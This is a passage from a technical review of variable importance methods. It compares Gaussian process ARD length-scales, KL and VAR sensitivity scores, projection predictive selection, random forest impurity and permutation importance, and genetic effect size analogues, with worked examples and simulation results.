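When input $j$ moves by a small $\delta$, the expected squared change in $f$ is about $\sigma_f^2\delta^2/\ell_j^2$, so ARD ranks inputs by the typical slope of $f$ under the prior, $\sigma_f/\ell_j$. For large moves, the expected squared change levels off at $2\sigma_f^2$, whatever the length-scale. For two standardised normal inputs with length-scales of 0.1 and 0.5, ARD scores the first as five times as relevant as the second. But if each input is replaced with an independent draw, the expected squared change in $f$ is $1.86\sigma_f^2$ for the first and $1.33\sigma_f^2$ for the second, a ratio of only 1.4.

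Variable importance in the fitted function can differ further from the ARD ranking, because the function need not look like a typical draw from the prior. A long length-scale can fit even a steep straight line well, because the line never bends. Piironen and Vehtari (2015), in *Projection Predictive Model Selection for Gaussian Processes*, warn that a short length-scale may indicate a strong effect or just a nonlinear one, which may be small.

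ARD partly accounts for the size of an effect. All inputs share one signal variance, so if two effects have the same shape, the weaker one changes $f$ less relative to $\sigma_f$ and tends to get a longer length-scale. Ranking inputs by length-scale is least reliable when their effects have different shapes.

### How well the data determine a length-scale

Two different length-scales can also fit the same data almost equally well. The best-known result concerns the exponential kernel, $\sigma^2 e^{-d/\phi}$, where $d$ is the distance between two points and $\phi$ acts as the length-scale. In 2004 Hao Zhang proved that increasingly dense observations in a bounded region determine the ratio $\sigma^2/\phi$ but neither parameter alone. For nearby points, the expected squared difference in $f$ is about $2(\sigma^2/\phi)d$, which depends only on the ratio and $d$. At $d = 0.01$, the exact value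 is 0.0199 when $\sigma^2 = \phi = 1$ and 0.01995 when $\sigma^2 = \phi = 2$.

The theorem covers the wider Matérn family of kernels, which includes the exponential, when all inputs share one length-scale. *Asymptotic analysis of maximum likelihood estimation of covariance parameters for Gaussian processes* (2020) explains that an analyst can fix the range at a wrong value, estimate only the variance, and still recover the correct combination of the two. Averaging over the parameters instead of maximising the likelihood does not help, because the posterior distribution cannot be expected to concentrate around the true variance and range either, according to *Bayesian Fixed-domain Asymptotics for Covariance Parameters in a Gaussian Process Model* (2020).

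Cai and *Variable selection for Gaussian processes via sensitivity analysis* (Paananen, Piironen and colleagues, 2017) both use Zhang's theorem as an argument against trusting ARD length-scales. But the theorem holds only for one to three inputs. With five or more, the data determine both Matérn parameters, and *Microergodicity implies orthogonality of Matérn fields on bounded domains in $\mathbb{R}^4$* (2026) proves that models with different ranges can also be told apart with four. The theorem also doesn't cover the squared-exponential kernel. *Maximum likelihood estimation for a bivariate Gaussian process under fixed domain asymptotics* (2016) cites a proof that this kernel's scale parameters can be estimated consistently.

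A similar ambiguity does arise for this kernel in finite samples. When the length-scales are long compared with the spread of the data, the expected change in f depends almost entirely on $\sigma_f/\ell_j$. Doubling $\sigma_f$ and every length-scale then barely changes the fit, and it leaves the ranking unchanged because it halves every relevance. This ambiguity alone therefore cannot explain why ARD would rank the inputs differently from one sample to the next.

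Multiple optima are a more likely cause. *A Tutorial Review of Bayesian Optimization with Gaussian Processes* (2026) notes that with few training points the marginal likelihood is flat or has several peaks. Each peak may correspond to a different set of relevant inputs, so the ranking can depend on where the optimiser starts. *How Bayesian Should Bayesian Optimisation Be?* (2021) finds that restarting from several points is often enough to avoid poor solutions, though it doesn't measure the uncertainty in the length-scales. Cai recommends comparing the marginal likelihood across restarts and treating a wide spread as a warning.

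### Priors that provably find the right inputs

Other Gaussian process models provably select the correct inputs in large samples. Jiang and Tokdar (2019), in *Variable Selection Consistency of Gaussian Process Regression*, study a prior that first draws a list of inputs and then a function of those inputs alone. A single scale parameter controls how fast the function varies along all the listed inputs, so there are no separate length-scales to compare. Jiang and Tokdar prove that the posterior probability of a wrong list goes to zero, even if the number of candidate inputs grows much faster than the sample size.

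The proof rules out both omitting a relevant input and including a superfluous one. A model that omits a relevant input stays a fixed distance from the true function, because the theorem assumes that every relevant input has a total effect above zero. A model with a superfluous input can represent the true function but learns it more slowly. For a function of $d$ inputs with smoothness $\beta$ (roughly, the number of derivatives it has), the best achievable error from $n$ observations shrinks like $n^{-\beta/(2\beta+d)}$. With $\beta = 2$ and 10,000 observations, this factor is 0.025 for one input and 0.046 for two, so the smaller model has the advantage.

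The theorem's assumptions are strong. The inputs must be independent and normal with equal variances, the number of relevant inputs must stay fixed, and the true function must have limited smoothness. *Bayesian model selection consistency and oracle inequality with intractable marginal likelihood* (2017) proves a similar result for another prior that selects inputs explicitly.

These results are compatible with Zhang's, because one can know that an input matters without knowing its length-scale. Zhang's theorem concerns the value of a continuous parameter as observations fill a fixed region, while Jiang and Tokdar's concerns a list of inputs, with observations drawn at random. Neither guarantees that plain ARD will find the right inputs, and Cai lists that question as an open problem. In the closest result Cai describes, Castillo and Randrianarisoa (2025) prove that a model with a heavy-tailed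 "horseshoe" prior on the length-scales themselves learns at nearly the best possible rate for the number of relevant inputs and effectively freezes the irrelevant ones.

### The KL method: a small shift in one input

Paananen and colleagues propose two replacements for ARD that use the predictions of the same fitted model. The first is based on the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how much one probability distribution differs from another. At each training point, the method shifts $x_j$ by a small amount $\Delta$ and compares the predictive distributions of the response before and after the shift. The score at that point is

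$$r = \frac{\sqrt{2\,D_{KL}}}{\Delta},$$

and the global score is its average over the training points.

With normal noise, both predictive distributions are normal. If they have means $\mu$ and $\mu'$ and standard deviations $s$ and $s'$, then

$$D_{KL} = \log\frac{s'}{s} + \frac{s^2 + (\mu - \mu')^2}{2s'^2} - \frac{1}{2}.$$

When the shift leaves the standard deviation unchanged, this reduces to $(\mu-\mu')^2/2s^2$. The square root of twice the divergence is then $|\mu-\mu'|/s$, and dividing by $\Delta$ and letting it shrink to zero gives

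$$r \to \frac{1}{s}\left|\frac{\partial \bar f}{\partial x_j}\right|.$$

The KL score is thus a derivative measure, like those used for neural networks, but it gives less weight to uncertain predictions. For example, a slope of 2 gets a score of 4 where the prediction's standard deviation is 0.5, and a score of 2 where it is 1. Paananen and colleagues used a shift of 0.0001 on standardised inputs and found that making it a hundred times larger or smaller made no noticeable difference.

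If the shift also changes the standard deviation, the limit has a second term:

$$r \to \frac{1}{s}\sqrt{\left(\frac{\partial \bar f}{\partial x_j}\right)^2 + 2\left(\frac{\partial s}{\partial x_j}\right)^2}.$$

An input can therefore have a KL score above zero even if the fitted function ignores it. *Uncertainty-aware Sensitivity Analysis Using Rényi Divergences* (Paananen, Andersen and Vehtari, 2019) gives an example with ten observations from a linear model in which $x_2$ has no effect. The estimated slope for $x_2$ was close to zero, but predictions became less certain as $x_2$ moved away from the centre of the data, and this change in uncertainty produced nearly all of its score. Two models with the same fitted function can thus get different KL scores, so the score is a function-space measure only if we count uncertainty as part of a model's predictions.

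### The VAR method: variance along one input

The second replacement ignores the uncertainty and moves the input over a realistic range. The VAR method holds the other inputs at their values for one observation, varies $x_j$ over its conditional distribution, and computes the variance of the fitted function. It then averages over the observations:

$$\mathrm{VAR}_j = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^n \mathrm{Var}\big[\bar f(x_j, x_{-j}^{(i)})\big], \qquad x_j \sim N(m_{ij}, s_j^2).$$

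Here $x_{-j}^{(i)}$ contains the other inputs of observation $i$. The mean $m_{ij}$ and variance $s_j^2$ come from treating all inputs as jointly normal, with the sample means and covariances. A weighted sum of predictions at a few chosen values of $x_j$ approximates the variance of the prediction.

If the inputs are normal and independent, the VAR score estimates the total effect. For $f = x_1x_2$, the variance along $x_1$ is $x_2^2$, which averages 1, so VAR detects the interaction. The score also depends on the correlation between inputs, because the method uses conditional sampling. If two standardised inputs have a correlation of 0.9, the conditional variance of each is 0.19, and an input with a slope of 1 scores only 0.19.

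VAR is much less sensitive than derivatives to small, rapid fluctuations. Contrary to what Cai writes, a mean squared derivative can be large for an input that changes the predictions rapidly but contributes little to them. In the cosine example for neural networks, the term $0.1\cos(100x_1)$ had a far larger mean squared derivative than $x_2$. The cosine term's variance is only 0.005, so VAR would rank a standardised $x_2$, with a variance of 1, first.

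### Eight effects of equal variance

Piironen and Vehtari designed a simple test of whether ARD confuses nonlinearity with importance, and Paananen and colleagues used it to compare all three scores. The response is a sum of eight sine curves,

$$y = \sum_{j=1}^8 A_j\sin(\phi_jx_j) + \varepsilon,$$

with frequencies $\phi_j$ evenly spaced from π/10 to π. The first effect is almost a straight line over the range of the data, and the eighth completes a full cycle. The amplitudes $A_j$ give each effect a variance of 1, so in terms of variance all eight inputs matter equally. The noise has a standard deviation of 0.3. Paananen and colleagues fitted the model to 300 observations and averaged the scores over 200 simulated data sets.

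With inputs drawn uniformly between −1 and 1, ARD, KL and VAR all favoured the nonlinear inputs. ARD favoured them by far the most and scored four of the eight inputs close to zero. An analyst who discarded those four would lose half of the signal. With normally distributed inputs (standard deviation 0.4), KL and VAR gave almost equal scores to all eight. Adding 42 irrelevant inputs produced the same pattern.

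The slopes of the true functions explain why the KL score depends on how the inputs are distributed. A straight line with a variance of 1 has a slope of 1 divided by the standard deviation of its input, so its slope is about 1.7 for the uniform inputs and 2.5 for the normal ones. The average absolute slope of the eighth effect changes much less, from 2.8 to 3.0. Under uniform sampling, a method based on slopes should therefore favour the nonlinear input, even with a perfect model. Whether this is a mistake depends on the purpose of the score, because the function does respond more strongly to small changes in $x_8$.

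VAR should not have this problem. Its formula gives the first and eighth inputs almost identical scores, 0.99 and 1.00, when applied to the true functions. The preference in the experiment probably comes from extrapolation, because VAR treats the uniform inputs as normally distributed, which places about 8% of the probability outside the range of the data.

A later simulation by Paananen and colleagues compared the scores when the effects differed in size rather than shape. Ten inputs had effects of the same shape, with strengths from 1 to 10, and the researchers repeated the test for six shapes. They used the exact derivative version of the KL method. With the true function as the model, VAR ranked the inputs less accurately than the derivative version for four shapes, more accurately for one and equally well for the last. When the researchers distorted the function at the edges of the data,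 both methods did better than permutation importance for all six shapes. That test favoured the KL method, because the model's predictive uncertainty was highest exactly where they had introduced the errors.

### Choosing inputs for smaller models

On real data nobody knows the true importances, so Paananen and colleagues tested whether each ranking helped build a good smaller model. They used five data sets from the UCI repository, a public collection of benchmarks.

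| Data set | Training observations | Test observations | Inputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Concrete | 80 | 23 | 7 |
| Pima Indians (classification) | 300 | 92 | 8 |
| Boston housing | 300 | 206 | 13 |
| Automobile | 150 | 43 | 38 |
| Crime | 400 | 1,592 | 102 |

For each of 50 random splits into training and test data, the researchers fitted a model with every input and ranked the inputs by ARD, KL and VAR. They then refitted the model with only the top input, the top two, and so on. They scored each refitted model by its average log predictive density on the test data. A model scores higher when it gives more probability to the responses that occurred, so the score depends on both accurate predictions and well-calibrated uncertainty.

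Both new methods produced better small models than ARD on all four regression data sets. The advantage was clearest for the first three or four inputs, and ARD never did better than the new methods further down the ranking. On the Pima Indians data, the gain was largest for models with one to three inputs.

The KL and VAR rankings were also more stable than ARD's. Paananen and colleagues measured how much the input chosen at each position in the ranking varied between splits. On the housing, automobile and crime data, ARD varied most in its first choice. For housing, KL and VAR put the same input first in most splits, while ARD switched between several. On the concrete data, all three methods always put the same two inputs last, but ARD was less consistent about their order, which alone explains its worse results with six of the seven inputs.

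All three methods' rankings would vary more between new samples than they do between these splits. Each training set from the concrete data contains 80 of the same 103 observations, so two of them share about 62 on average. The comparison between methods is still fair, because all three used the same splits.

These tests measure how useful a ranking is for choosing inputs to retrain on, not how much the full model depends on each input. For example, if two inputs carry the same information, the full model may use both, while a model retrained on fewer inputs needs only one. KL and VAR score each input separately, so neither accounts for duplication among the top-ranked inputs.

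### Projecting the full model onto fewer inputs

The projection predictive method of Piironen and Vehtari does account for duplication. It looks for a smaller model whose predictions are as close as possible to the full model's. In linear regression with normal noise, the smaller model's coefficients come from an ordinary least-squares fit to the full model's fitted values instead of the observed responses. (The effect size analogue projects a nonlinear fitted function onto the inputs in the same way.) The search starts with no inputs and repeatedly adds the one that brings the predictions closest to the full model's, so once an input is included, adding a near-duplicate brings them little closer.

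The method is harder to apply to Gaussian processes because they are flexible. With very short length-scales, a model with the wrong inputs can pass through every training response, and so match the full model at the training points while predicting badly elsewhere. Piironen and Vehtari require the smaller model to satisfy the usual equations for a Gaussian process posterior, and add a noise term to account for the variation that the missing inputs explained. They choose its kernel parameters to minimise the KL divergence from the full model's posterior.

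On the eight sine effects with uniform inputs, removing any one input caused the same average projection error. On the housing, automobile and crime data, the projection method needed fewer inputs than ARD to come close to the full model's accuracy. Most of the gain came from the order in which it added inputs. Refitting the chosen models by maximum marginal likelihood gave similar accuracy. Even with every input, the projected housing model did not quite match the full one, probably because it used a single set of kernel parameters, whereas the full model averaged over 100.

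The search took about 40 minutes for the housing data, 4 hours for the automobile data and 15 hours for the crime data. Paananen and colleagues acknowledge that projection can give better results than KL or VAR, but it requires much more computation. In the table below, $p$ is the number of inputs and $n$ the number of observations.

| Method | What it uses | Growth in cost after the first fit |
|---|---|---|
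| ARD | Length-scales | None |
| VAR | Fitted function along each input | $pn^2$ |
| KL | Predictive distribution after a small shift | $pn^3$ |
| Projection | Predictions of many smaller models | $p^2n^3$ |

### When length-scales are good enough

ARD's critics accept giving each input its own length-scale, which often improves the fit, but object to reading the length-scales as a ranking of importance. Cai defends ARD as a first step that takes little computation, and considers its ranking usually correct with up to about 20 inputs and a few thousand observations, provided that the analyst standardises the inputs and restarts the optimiser several times.

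ARD becomes less reliable as irrelevant inputs accumulate. Cai fitted models to 150 observations with three relevant inputs of decreasing strength and a growing number of irrelevant ones. With 40 inputs in total, the two strongest still stood out, but the weakest relevant input was almost indistinguishable from the irrelevant ones. This is partly because distances between random points become more alike in high dimensions, which leaves a distance-based kernel with little information for telling inputs apart.

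The problem of mixed linear and nonlinear effects appeared with only eight inputs, so having few inputs does not solve it. ARD is more reliable for screening out inputs that have no effect on the function, because an extremely long length-scale makes the fitted function flat along that input over the range of the data. A moderately long length-scale could just as well come from a strong linear effect.

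Some researchers use length-scales alongside other measures. *Spectral Signatures of Spinning Dust from Grain Ensembles in Diverse Environments* (2026), a study of radiation from interstellar dust, calls $1/\ell_j$ a convenient measure of relative importance. It also uses the Gaussian process to compute each input's share of the output variance. When the inputs are correlated, it recommends giving more weight to permutation importance and measures of statistical dependence.

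ARD requires little computation, which is a strong reason to prefer it to projection but a weak reason to prefer it to VAR. The slowest step in fitting a Gaussian process is factorising an $n \times n$ matrix, and Cai's example fit, with ten restarts, requires about 1,000 factorisations. VAR can reuse the last one for all its predictions.

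## Random forests: split scores against permutation

A random forest averages the predictions of several hundred decision trees. Each tree is a series of questions such as "is $x_3$ above 0.7?", so the forest has no coefficients or length-scales. *From unbiased MDI Feature Importance to Explainable AI for Trees* (2020) notes that most forest software uses impurity importance by default, which measures how much the splits on an input reduce training error. The main alternative is permutation importance, which measures how much prediction error rises after shuffling an input's values.

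### How a tree credits its inputs

The standard algorithm for growing a regression tree, CART, starts with all the training observations in one group, or node. It tries every threshold on every input and chooses the split that leaves the least variance in the response within the two new groups. It then splits each new group the same way until the groups are small enough. For each final group, or leaf, the tree predicts the average response.

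If node $A$ has $N_A$ observations and splits into groups $L$ and $R$, the reduction in variance is

$$\Delta_A = \mathrm{Var}_A(y) - \frac{N_L}{N_A}\mathrm{Var}_L(y) - \frac{N_R}{N_A}\mathrm{Var}_R(y).$$

In regression, "impurity" is another word for this variance. The impurity importance of $x_j$ adds up the reductions from every split on $x_j$, weighting each by the share of the $n$ training observations in the node:

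$$I_j = \sum_{A \text{ split on } x_j} \frac{N_A}{n}\,\Delta_A.$$

A forest grows each tree on a bootstrap sample, $n$ random draws with replacement from the $n$ observations. At each split, the algorithm considers only a random subset of the inputs, by default a third of them in regression. The forest's importance score for an input is the average of the trees' scores for that input.

In *Trees, forests, and impurity-based variable importance in regression*, Scornet (2020) shows that a tree's scores add up to the variance of the training responses minus the training error. The total therefore has a clear meaning, but each input's share of it depends on the order of the splits.

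### One function, two trees

Suppose $f = x_1x_2$, where the inputs are independent and each is 0 or 1 with equal probability. Then $f$ equals 1 for a quarter of the observations, so its variance is 3/16. Suppose a tree splits on $x_1$ first. In the group with $x_1 = 0$, $f$ is always 0, and in the group with $x_1 = 1$, it has a variance of 1/4. The split reduces the average variance to 2/16, so $x_1$ gets a credit of 1/16. The tree then splits the $x_1 = 1$ group on $x_2$, which removes the remaining 2/16.

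| Score | $x_1$ | $x_2$ |
|---|---|---|
| Impurity importance, $x_1$ split first | 1/16 | 2/16 |
| Impurity importance, $x_2$ split first | 2/16 | 1/16 |
| Permutation importance, either tree | 0.25 | 0.25 |

Both trees compute the same function. Impurity importance is a parameter-space measure because calculating it requires the splits and the training responses in each node, and the predictions alone do not determine either. In this example, the input that the tree splits on first gets only its main effect, 1/16, and the other gets its total effect. Permutation importance doesn't depend on the order of the splits. Shuffling $x_1$ changes its value for half of the observations, which alters the prediction only when $x_2 = 1$, so a quarter of the predictions are wrong by 1.

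An input's impurity score can fall when its effect grows. *Consistent Individualized Feature Attribution for Tree Ensembles* (Lundberg, Erion and Lee, 2018) compares two small trees that score patients by fever and cough, with all four combinations equally common. The first tree gives 80 to patients with both symptoms and 0 to everyone else, and it splits on fever first. The second tree adds 10 for every patient with a cough, so it splits on cough first. The impurity score of cough drops from 800 to 625, while that of fever rises from 400 to 800. The permutation importance of cough rises from 1,600 to 2,050, and that of fever stays at 1,600.

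Averaging over many trees reduces the effect of split order. If half the trees in a forest split on $x_1$ first and half on $x_2$, each input in the product example scores 1.5/16. Scornet recommends averaging for this reason, but the result still depends on how often the algorithm chooses each order.

The order stops mattering when the inputs are independent and the true function is a sum of effects, one for each input. Scornet proves that the impurity score of each input then converges to the variance of its effect, provided the trees stop growing while their leaves still contain many observations. Permutation importance converges to twice that variance, so the two measures rank the inputs identically, as they did in linear regression.

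The problem also arises without interactions when inputs are correlated. Scornet analyses $y = x_1 + x_2 + \alpha x_3$ plus noise, where $x_1$ and $x_2$ are strongly correlated and $x_3$ is independent of both. CART splits on $x_3$ first only if $\alpha > 2$. When the correlation is nearly perfect, one tree may assign almost all of the pair's importance to $x_1$ and another may assign it to $x_2$.

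### Computing permutation importance

Breiman introduced the original version for classification in *Random Forests* (2001). Each tree's bootstrap sample leaves out about 37% of the observations, and these out-of-bag observations serve as that tree's test set. For each tree, Breiman shuffles one input once among the out-of-bag observations and records the tree's new predictions. Each observation's final class is the majority vote of the trees that did not train on it. The input's score is the percentage increase in the misclassification rate.

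Breiman applied permutation to the votes of 435 US congressmen on 16 issues. Shuffling the votes on one issue tripled the error in predicting a congressman's party, and a forest that used only that issue was about as accurate as one that used all 16. In data on diabetes, the two top-ranked inputs carried some of the same information. The first alone gave an error of 29.7%. Adding the second lowered it only to 29.4%, while adding the third instead lowered it to 26.4%.

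For regression, the usual loss is squared error. *Visualizing the Feature Importance for Black Box Models* (2018) describes a version that compares each tree's out-of-bag error before and after shuffling, then averages the differences over the trees. The SAS manual *The HPFOREST Procedure* notes that Breiman measured the loss of the whole forest, whereas later authors generally average over trees.

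These two versions can disagree when inputs are correlated. Suppose $x_1$ and $x_2$ are always equal, with variance 1, and the response equals both. Half of the trees predict $x_1$ and the other half predict $x_2$. Shuffling $x_1$ raises the squared error of the first half by 2 and leaves the second half unchanged, so the average increase per tree is 1. But the forest predicts $(x_1 + x_2)/2$, and its squared error rises by only 0.5. If every tree predicted $(x_1 + x_2)/2$, the forest would compute the same function, but both versions would give 0.5. Averaging over trees therefore gives a function-space measure of each tree but not of the forest. With independent inputs, the two versions agree in large samples.

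The model-agnostic version avoids this ambiguity by treating the model as a single function $f$. The analyst computes the error of $f$ on some data set, shuffles the column for $x_j$, computes the error again and takes the difference. With $m$ shuffles $\pi_1, \dots, \pi_m$, the score is

$$\mathrm{PI}_j = \frac{1}{mn}\sum_{k=1}^m\sum_{i=1}^n\Big[\big(y_i - f(x_{\pi_k(i),j},\, x_{i,-j})\big)^2 - \big(y_i - f(x_i)\big)^2\Big],$$

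where $x_{i,-j}$ contains the other inputs of observation $i$. *Grouped Feature Importance and Combined Features Effect Plot* (2021) explains this average as an approximation to the expected rise in error when an independent draw from the same distribution replaces $x_j$. This is marginal sampling, which can require extrapolation when inputs are correlated.

*Permutation feature importance*, a guide to the Python library scikit-learn, gives an example that shuffles each variable 30 times in validation data from diabetes patients. Shuffling a blood measurement lowered the model's $R^2$, its share of variance explained, by 0.204 on average. The drops for body mass index, blood pressure and sex were 0.176, 0.088 and 0.056. These four drops add up to 0.524, more than the model's $R^2$ of 0.356. The sum can exceed $R^2$ because a wrong value increases the error more than a missing one, which is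 also why the factor of two appears in linear regression.

Some versions divide the new error by the old one instead of subtracting. *All Models are Wrong, but Many are Useful* (2018) defines model reliance as this ratio. For a single model, both methods rank the inputs the same way, but the ratio is undefined when the original error is zero, as in the product example. The paper also removes the randomness of shuffling by pairing each observation with every other observation's value of the input. This takes $n(n-1)$ predictions, so the paper also offers a version that needs fewer, which swaps values between two halves of the sample.

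### Inputs with more possible splits

CART chooses the best of all available splits, so an input with more possible splits has more chances to look useful by luck. There is one way to divide two categories into two groups, but seven ways to divide four and 524,287 ways to divide 20.

Strobl, Boulesteix and colleagues (2007), in *Bias in random forest variable importance measures*, measured the resulting bias in simulated classification data. Each data set had 120 observations, a yes-or-no response, one continuous input and four categorical inputs with 2, 4, 10 and 20 categories. In the first experiment, none of the inputs was related to the response. Over 1,000 simulations, impurity importance (based on the Gini index, the usual impurity measure for classification) was much higher for the continuous input and those with many categories. Permutation importance averaged close to zero for all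 five inputs, but it varied most for the input with 20 categories.

In the second experiment, the two-category input was informative. The probability of a "yes" was $0.5 - r$ in one category and $0.5 + r$ in the other. Even with $r = 0.2$, impurity importance failed to identify this input. The table shows how often this input had the highest permutation importance, compared with the 20% of the time that a random guess would pick it.

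| Forest | r = 0.05 | r = 0.10 | r = 0.15 | r = 0.20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard, bootstrap samples | 19% | 41% | 70% | 93% |
| Conditional inference, bootstrap samples | 32% | 65% | 91% | 99% |
| Conditional inference, subsamples | 37% | 73% | 94% | 99% |

Conditional inference forests choose the input for each split with a significance test that accounts for the number of categories, then choose where to split it. Strobl and colleagues also recommend training each tree on a random 63.2% of the observations, drawn without replacement. Bootstrap samples repeat some observations and omit others, which exaggerates chance associations, especially for inputs with many categories.

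Part of the problem is the standard forest itself, which places uninformative inputs near the top of many trees. Shuffling those inputs therefore changes many predictions, and the score varies more. These splits also make the predictions less accurate. With $r = 0.2$, the standard forest misclassified 40% of new observations, compared with 34% for the conditional inference forest with subsampling. The best possible rate was 30%.

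The bias matters less when inputs are of the same type. Strobl and colleagues also analysed 876 sites in plant RNA, using 43 inputs, 41 of which had four categories. The permutation scores from all their forests largely agreed with earlier results based on impurity. The *rfVarImpOOB vignette*, a guide to an R package, shows the bias with inputs of different types, using Titanic passenger data. Impurity importance ranked passenger ID third in a model that also included age, sex and ticket class, even after the IDs were randomly shuffled.

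### Removing noise from impurity scores

In deep trees, inputs get credit for fitting noise. If every leaf contains one observation, the training error is zero and the scores add up to the full variance of the response. If half of that variance is noise, half of the total score comes from fitting noise. Scornet therefore warns against using impurity scores from fully grown trees. Li and Wang (2019), in *A Debiased MDI Feature Importance Measure for Random Forests*, prove that the expected bias for irrelevant inputs is larger in deep trees than in shallow ones.

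Their correction starts from another way of writing the score. Each split on $x_j$ moves an observation's prediction from the average of the old node to the average of the new one. If $g_j(x_i)$ is the sum of these movements for observation $i$, then

$$I_j = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^n g_j(x_i)\,y_i.$$

In the training data, even a split on noise moves predictions towards the observed responses, so the score is positive. Li and Wang compute the average on out-of-bag observations instead. There, a split on noise is as likely to move predictions away from the responses as towards them, so an irrelevant input scores about zero on average. Zhou and Hooker (2019), in *Unbiased Measurement of Feature Importance in Tree-Based Methods*, also use separate data to correct the credit for each split.

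*The revival of the Gini importance?* (Nembrini, König and Wright, 2018) proposes a correction that needs no separate data. The algorithm gives every input a shuffled copy and lets the trees split on either. An input's score is the credit from splits on the original minus the credit from splits on the copy, which has the same number of possible splits but no relation to the response. In simulations with inputs unrelated to the response, the corrected scores were centred on zero, although their spread still increased with the number of categories.

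This correction is fast. On 380,157 genetic variants from an Alzheimer's study, growing the forest and computing the scores took about 9 minutes, compared with 7 minutes for ordinary impurity importance and 6 hours for permutation importance. But the splits on shuffled copies can make predictions worse. Nembrini and colleagues therefore recommend growing a separate forest for prediction, which means the scores describe a different model from the one that makes the predictions.

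None of these corrections makes impurity importance a function-space measure. The product example contains no noise, so with enough data the out-of-bag formula still gives 1/16 to the input the tree splits on first and 2/16 to the other.

### Training data or held-out data

An overfitted model depends on noise. For example, a fully grown tree can use one continuous input to memorise a response that is pure noise with variance 1.

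| Score of the input | Value |
|---|---|
| Impurity importance | 1 |
| Permutation importance, training data | 2 |
| Permutation importance, new data | 0 |
| Mean squared change in prediction after shuffling, new data | 2 |

On the training data, the tree is always right before shuffling and no better than a random guess afterwards. The high training score correctly describes the model, since every prediction depends on the input, but it would be wrong to conclude that the input is related to the response. On new data, the input still determines the predictions but does not make them more accurate, which explains the scores there, as in the earlier example of $f = x_1$ with an unrelated response.

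According to the documentation for ELI5, a Python library for explaining models, an analyst can inspect a model by permuting its training data, but this does not show which inputs matter for generalisation. The scikit-learn documentation recommends held-out data for that purpose. If an input scores much higher on the training data than on held-out data, the model has probably used it to overfit. *All Models are Wrong, but Many are Useful* proves that an analyst can train a model and estimate its reliance on the same data if the class of possible models is restricted enough, which is not the case for fully grown trees.

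Breiman's out-of-bag scores are already computed on data held out from each tree. They can be negative, because shuffling an irrelevant input sometimes improves the predictions by chance. Nembrini and colleagues describe a significance test that combines the negative scores with their mirror images to estimate how scores vary by chance, so it works only when there are many irrelevant inputs. Ordinary out-of-bag scores are not quite symmetric around zero, so the test needs either the corrected impurity scores or a version of permutation importance that grows a forest on each half of the data and evaluates it on the other half.

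### One fixed permutation

Random shuffles give slightly different scores each time, and repeating them is slow. *One Permutation Is All You Need* (Dorador, 2025) replaces them with a single fixed permutation. The method sorts an input's values and shifts each by half the length of the list, wrapping around at the end. With six observations, the smallest value trades places with the fourth smallest, the second with the fifth, and the third with the sixth. This shift moves every value, whereas a random shuffle leaves one in its original place on average.

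Dorador tested the method in 192 simulated scenarios, using linear and logistic regression models because their coefficients provide the correct scores. These are the averages for the 48 scenarios with a linear relationship and a numerical response:

| Method | Correlation with correct scores | Time (milliseconds) |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed shift of ranks | 0.953 | 24.9 |
| Fixed shift of row positions | 0.941 | 19.4 |
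| One random shuffle | 0.900 | 17.1 |
| Ten random shuffles | 0.910 | 98.4 |

The fixed shift gives the same result every time and takes about a quarter as long as ten shuffles, but it probably does not explain most of the gain in accuracy. Averaging ten shuffles removes 90% of the variance that shuffling causes, yet it raised the correlation by only 0.01, so removing the rest could hardly add another 0.04. The gain more likely comes from the difference in scores. Dorador's score is the squared change in the prediction, while the random-shuffle score is the rise in prediction error, which also depends on noise in the response.

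Shifting ranks also changes what the score measures, because the new value depends on the old one. In a linear model, a uniformly distributed input scores 1.5 times as high as it does with random shuffles, and a fair binary input scores twice as high. The importance ranking can therefore change when a model has inputs of different types.

The method fails completely for some nonlinear functions. If $f = \sin(4\pi x)$ and $x$ is uniform between 0 and 1, moving $x$ by half the range leaves every prediction unchanged, so the model's only input scores zero. Dorador's tests could not reveal this because none of the fitted models had such a shape. Shifting row positions avoids the problem if the rows are in random order. With an even number of rows, it makes the same swaps as the half-sample version of model reliance. Shifting row positions is safer for a random forest, because the fitted function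 can rise and fall many times along one input.

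## Genetic association: projecting or shifting the fitted function

Geneticists search DNA for variants that influence a trait, such as body weight or cholesterol. For each person or animal, they record the trait and the number of copies (0, 1 or 2) of one version of each variant. The standard analysis fits a separate linear regression for each variant and reports its slope, called the effect size, with a p-value. Nonlinear models can predict a trait better when variants interact, but they do not produce an effect size for each variant.

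Length-scales cannot fill this gap when there are thousands of variants. *Variable Prioritization in Nonlinear Black Box Methods* (Crawford, Flaxman and colleagues, 2018) fits a Gaussian process with one length-scale for all inputs, set to the median distance between individuals. No model parameter is specific to one variant, so an importance score has to come from the predictions.

Crawford et al. and Winn-Nuñez et al. both call their model a "weight-space" Gaussian process, which can mislead. A weight-space formulation normally puts a prior on the coefficients of basis functions. Both papers instead put the prior on the function's values, writing $y = f + \varepsilon$ with $f \sim N(0, K)$. Despite the name, their importance scores describe the fitted function.

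### One slope for each variant

Ordinary linear regression estimates the effect sizes as $\hat\beta = X^\dagger y$. Here $X$ is the table of inputs, with one row per individual, and $X^\dagger$ is its generalised inverse. If there are more individuals than inputs and no input is a linear combination of the others, $X^\dagger = (X^\top X)^{-1}X^\top$. The effect size analogue replaces the observed responses with the fitted function's values at the same individuals:

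$$\tilde\beta = X^\dagger f.$$

The entries of $\tilde\beta$ are the slopes of the linear function that best approximates $f$ at the observations. If $f$ is linear, they are its coefficients. Two models that make the same predictions have the same $\tilde\beta$, so $\tilde\beta$ is a function-space measure.

The posterior distribution of $\tilde\beta$ follows from that of $f$. If the noise variance $\sigma_n^2$ is known, the values of $f$ at the observations have a normal posterior with mean $m$, given by the usual Gaussian process prediction formula, and covariance $V = K - K(K+\sigma_n^2 I)^{-1}K$. Multiplying by $X^\dagger$ gives a normal posterior for $\tilde\beta$ with mean $X^\dagger m$ and covariance $X^\dagger V X^{\dagger\top}$. Crawford and colleagues also estimate the noise variance, so they draw 10,000 samples of $f$, project each one and approximate the results with a normal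 distribution.

Winn-Nuñez and colleagues write that increasing an input by 1 raises $f$ by $\tilde\beta_j$ if nothing else changes, but this is true only for a linear function. Suppose that 0, 1 and 2 copies of a variant are equally common and $f = x^2$. The best linear slope is 2, but the first copy raises the prediction by 1 and the second by 3. The slope would also change if the variant became rarer, even if $f$ stayed the same.

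### RATE: fixing one effect at zero

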